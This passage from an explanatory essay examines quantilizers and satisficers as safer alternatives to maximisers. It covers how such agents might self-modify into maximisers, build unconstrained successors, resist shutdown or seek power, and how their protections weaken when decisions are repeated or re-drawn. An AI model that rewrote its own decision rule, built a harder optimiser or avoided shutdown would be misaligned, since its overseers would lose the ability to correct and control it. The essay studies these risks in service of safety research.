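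The limit is much lower if each month's loss depends only on that month's plan and the total loss is the sum of the monthly losses. Quantilising then multiplies each month's expected loss by at most 1/q, so it multiplies the expected total by at most 1/q. In case B, where the top plan has the hidden loss, copying ordinary practice leads to an average of 0.12 bad months a year, and quantilising leads to 0.27. This kind of assumption also makes long plans easier to calculate. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes that losses are independent and generalises repeated quantilising to agents whose actions change their situation. It gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time, so the amount of computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

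Quantilising decisions separately gives weaker protection against losses that depend on a combination of them. Suppose two departments each send their senior doctor home on a Friday night in one rota out of 100. The hospital can manage without one of the doctors but not without both, and both are ordinarily away one time in 10,000. If each department quantilises with q at 0.1, each could send its doctor home as often as one time in ten, and both doctors could then be away one time in 100. If the hospital quantilises the two rotas together, both will be away at most one time in 1,000.

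Taylor gives a more extreme case. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution makes the two equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. One possible record is the code of a hostile AI system. A trader that followed this sequence exactly would make each trade only twice as likely as usual, so anyone who assumed that losses add up would conclude that it did at most twice the harm of random trading. But the probability that random trading would produce the sequence is 1 in 2^1,000,000. Taylor doesn't expect separate quantilising to produce it either, and suspects that the method is usually safe. An assumption that would justify this is missing. It would have to be loose enough to allow separate draws and strict enough to rule out the hostile program.

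### Quantilising a whole course of action

An agent can keep the original limit of 1/q on harm, however many steps it takes, by ranking complete courses of action and drawing one of the best. It then performs worse than if it quantilised each step separately. In 100 of Taylor's number games, ordinary play scores 50 on average. Quantilising each game at 12.5 per cent scores about 94, but quantilising the whole series at 12.5 per cent scores only about 55, because hardly any series do well in every game. An agent could score more by using a much smaller fraction, but its limit on harm would be correspondingly weaker, and it would have to search through far more possible series.

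Carey tested whole-policy quantilising in three simulated games by training agents to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of recorded human runs. In each game the proxy differed from true performance. A car trying to reach a finish line earned reward for moving right, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

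Maximising the proxy went wrong in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every game, but they beat plain imitation of all the runs only in hopping, where a q of 0.01 did much better and larger fractions made little difference. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey notes that a real quantilizer has only a sample of the base distribution and learns only an approximation of the runs it selects. Small fractions make both problems worse because they leave fewer runs to learn from. In hopping, a q of 0.01 leaves 38 of the 3,835 runs.

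People can also undo the protection by running a quantilizer again whenever its action achieves nothing. Suppose that 98.9 per cent of its draws achieve nothing, 1 per cent are useful and safe, and 0.1 per cent are impressive but harmful. A single draw is harmful one time in 1,000. If the operators keep drawing until an action achieves something, that final action is harmful one time in 11. So the base distribution has to be safe among the actions that achieve something, which is a stronger requirement than being safe overall.

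### Building a maximiser to reach a modest target

A satisficer seems less likely to cause trouble over time, because it stops when it has enough. Armstrong disputes this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He imagines an agent that values paperclips and is content with an expected total of 9, so it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. If this agent can modify itself, it has an easy way to reach its level, because

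E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists]

A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So if a satisficer has any plan that reaches its required level of expected utility, turning itself into a maximiser will reach that level too, unless other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. When the plan is complicated and the self-rewrite is simple, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest acceptable option. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless something reliably stops them from becoming maximisers.

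His argument shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, not that the satisficer prefers it. But a commenter found a case in which it is the only acceptable choice. Sally, a satisficer with a level of 9, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her level. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9, and her expected total will be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

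Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy before the toss, including a commitment to refuse the 9. Armstrong takes this to mean that a satisficer who plans this way already behaves like a maximiser. Another commenter points out that the two still differ whenever several strategies reach the level, because the satisficer can then choose any of them. Sally has trouble because her level equals the most she can expect. With a level of 8.5 or less, she could remain a satisficer.

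Other commenters object to Armstrong's definition, arguing that if Sally's utility is capped at 9 paperclips, she values 9 and 10 equally and gains nothing by changing. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and that the dispute is about words. A more useful suggestion is to reject totals that are too high as well as too low, for instance by accepting only an expected total between 8 and 11. An agent with that target would have a reason not to create a maximiser, which would overshoot. The SatisfIA project's aspirations work similarly when the range has an upper limit.

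It is harder to write a rule that keeps an ordinary satisficer from changing. Armstrong considered requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the satisficing level once it has reached it. He thinks the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it got there, so that no new information could lower its expected utility. Forbidding the agent to change its own code doesn't prevent it from building a separate maximiser, which may keep going after the satisficer has reached its level. A helper that optimises nothing could also do a great deal of damage, for example a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself.

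The danger also depends on how the satisficer searches. Suppose the hospital can delegate to a contractor who always picks the top-scoring plan. Delegating scores 100, so it joins the 21 plans that meet a level of 80. If the hospital checks options in random order and takes the first acceptable one, it delegates only one time in 22. Even so, its average result in case B falls from 42 to about −0.5, because the top plan can now be chosen in two ways. An agent that checks the simplest options first might delegate every time.

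### Whether a quantilizer keeps its own rule

Taylor's answer is that a quantilizer is unlikely to pick such an unusual action. If people would build a powerful maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. If hospitals delegate to that contractor one time in 10,000, the hospital that draws from the top 45 per cent of ordinary actions does so at most one time in 4,500, and loses about 0.2 points as a result.

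This protection weakens with repetition, because building a maximiser once may be enough to defeat it. Over 10,000 separate decisions, a chance of one in 10,000 per decision becomes about 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a person making the same decisions. The protection also depends on the base distribution, since writing a program that maximises something is routine for an agent that does software engineering.

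Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. It ranks successors by expected proxy utility, and a successor that optimises harder will usually rank higher. Suppose the engineers it imitates would set a new quantilizer's q anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. A quantilizer with a q of 0.45 would then choose its successor's q from between 0 and 0.45, with an average of 0.225. Only the base distribution limits this shift towards harder optimisation, so designers who want the rule to last must build that distribution from people who would keep the rule.

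Satisficers do better at trusting a future self to pursue the same goals when they can't predict what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant report that the formal solutions to this problem so far cover only limited decision rules, such as satisficers aiming for a threshold. But a satisficer that can trust its successor might still build one that isn't a satisficer.

### Options that keep other options open

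An agent that neither rewrites itself nor builds a maximiser might still resist being switched off or gather resources, because doing so makes many different goals easier to achieve. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this tendency doesn't depend on maximisation.

They illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three possible endings: a ghost catches the player at once, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. A maximiser goes to the ghost in two of the six assignments. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 never goes to the ghost in two assignments, and goes there half the time in the other four. Averaged over all six, both rules end with the ghost one time in three.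 So does a quantilizer that gives the endings equal base probabilities, whatever its fraction. Making the search softer doesn't change this average, because two of the three endings require surviving.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing its utility function can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose set B contains n copies of set A, where each copy is made by swapping the labels of some outcomes. Then, for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements make the rule favour B as make it favour A. They prove this for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, including rules that minimise utility.

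Having more options is not enough, because the options must also match. Suppose an agent can choose a guaranteed cherry, a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of a banana, or the same gamble with the chances reversed. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, the cherry is best in four of the six ways to assign them to the fruits, even though there are two gambles and only one guaranteed option.

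The result for quantilizers assumes a base distribution that gives every available option the same probability, where the options are final outcomes, or gambles over them, rather than immediate actions. Turner and Tadepalli liken the distinction to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that presses buttons at random in Pac-Man soon dies, but one that picks a random ending and knows how to reach it usually has to survive first.

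Taylor proposes a base distribution drawn from human behaviour, which the proof doesn't cover. Rearranging the utilities doesn't change how often people do things, so actions that seize control can still become at most 1/q times as likely as they are in that distribution, whatever the utility function. The proof does apply if a designer lists every plan a system could carry out and draws evenly from the best of them. A satisficer that chooses at random from everything acceptable has no such protection.

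The learning algorithm's capability also matters. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals for the final screen require leaving the room. DQN, an early learning algorithm, couldn't find its way out, so no choice of reward would make it leave. An algorithm that explores better can be redirected from a key in the first room to a sword elsewhere by swapping the rewards for the two objects. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, they will become easier to redirect and will more often produce agents that seek power.

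"Power" here means a position from which an agent could achieve many different goals, and the proof counts those goals without estimating how likely each one is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises an earlier theorem for maximisers on both points and expects much of the criticism to apply to later theorems based on it. Thorstad argues that a tendency to keep options open, or to avoid being switched off, is much weaker than a tendency to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save whales will prefer to be in a better position to save them, but disempowering people might even reduce its options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

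Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would do the same, designers have an easy remedy. But a sensible agent might see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to whether agents will avoid shutdown.

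Thorstad's other main objection is that a rearranged utility function may not be one the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

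These objections give good reason not to treat the proportion of goals that favour seeking power as the probability that a trained system will seek it, because training doesn't assign utilities to outcomes by shuffling them. But the objections don't affect the comparison between decision rules. If a badly chosen goal would lead a maximiser to avoid shutdown, setting a good-enough level or choosing at random, with equal chances, from the best plans doesn't remove the incentive. Any protection has to come from the goal, the agent's limited abilities or a base distribution in which seizing control is rare.

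### The same tests for an agent that models its uncertainty

An agent that maximises a mixture utility can evaluate a whole course of action at once. If its candidate utility functions include the loss from sending both doctors home, it will count that loss when it evaluates the combination. If they don't, nothing limits how often it repeats the mistake. Suppose the hospital avoids the top plan out of suspicion and takes plan 99 every month, but that plan has the hidden loss. If nobody notices, the hospital gets −10,812 over a year, whereas drawing from the top 45 plans gives about 670 on average. If the loss becomes visible after a month and the hospital knows that only one plan is bad, it can switch to the top plan and finish the year with 199. Learning therefore helps a lot, but only when the feedback includes what the proxy left out.

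An agent that maximizes a probability-weighted mixture of candidate utility functions has a clear reason to give its successor the same mixture, because a successor with different goals would usually do worse by it. This gives the agent a stability that a quantilizer lacks, but it also passes on any mistakes in the mixture, such as a missing candidate or too low a probability for the true one.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also applies to averaging candidate utility functions, since a mixture of utility functions is itself a utility function, so averaging doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open. Designers who know that seizing control would be bad can write that into every candidate, as Armstrong would recommend, but they have to recognise the many forms that seizing control might take.

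Uncertainty about its objective can give an agent reason to keep its options open. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a game in which people tell an agent its objective only after it has started to act. The agent's best policy is to maximise its expected performance over the plausible objectives. Suppose there are two, and committing to one now earns 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while waiting for the answer earns 9. If both are equally likely, committing earns 5 on average, so the agent waits. Once it gives either objective a probability above 90 per cent, it commits to that one.

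Its caution therefore fades as it becomes confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. Suppose the hospital starts with a 50 per cent chance that the top plan has the hidden loss, and asks reviewers who would each have an even chance of noticing it. After six reviewers find nothing, the probability is about 1.5 per cent, and the hospital still prefers plan 99. After a seventh, it is about 0.8 per cent, and the hospital takes the top plan. This is the right decision if the reviewers are independent. But if they all share one blind spot, the probability should still be a third, as it was after the first report, and the top plan's expected value is −233. A quantilizer drawing from the top 45 plans would pick the top plan one time in 45, however many reviewers approved it.

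Turner also studied a safeguard that doesn't depend on doubt about the main goal. The agent completes its task but is penalised for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. In small simulated worlds, this produced cautious behaviour even when the other goals were random. A factory robot with such a penalty would have a reason not to break expensive equipment even if it were wrongly certain about what its designers wanted.
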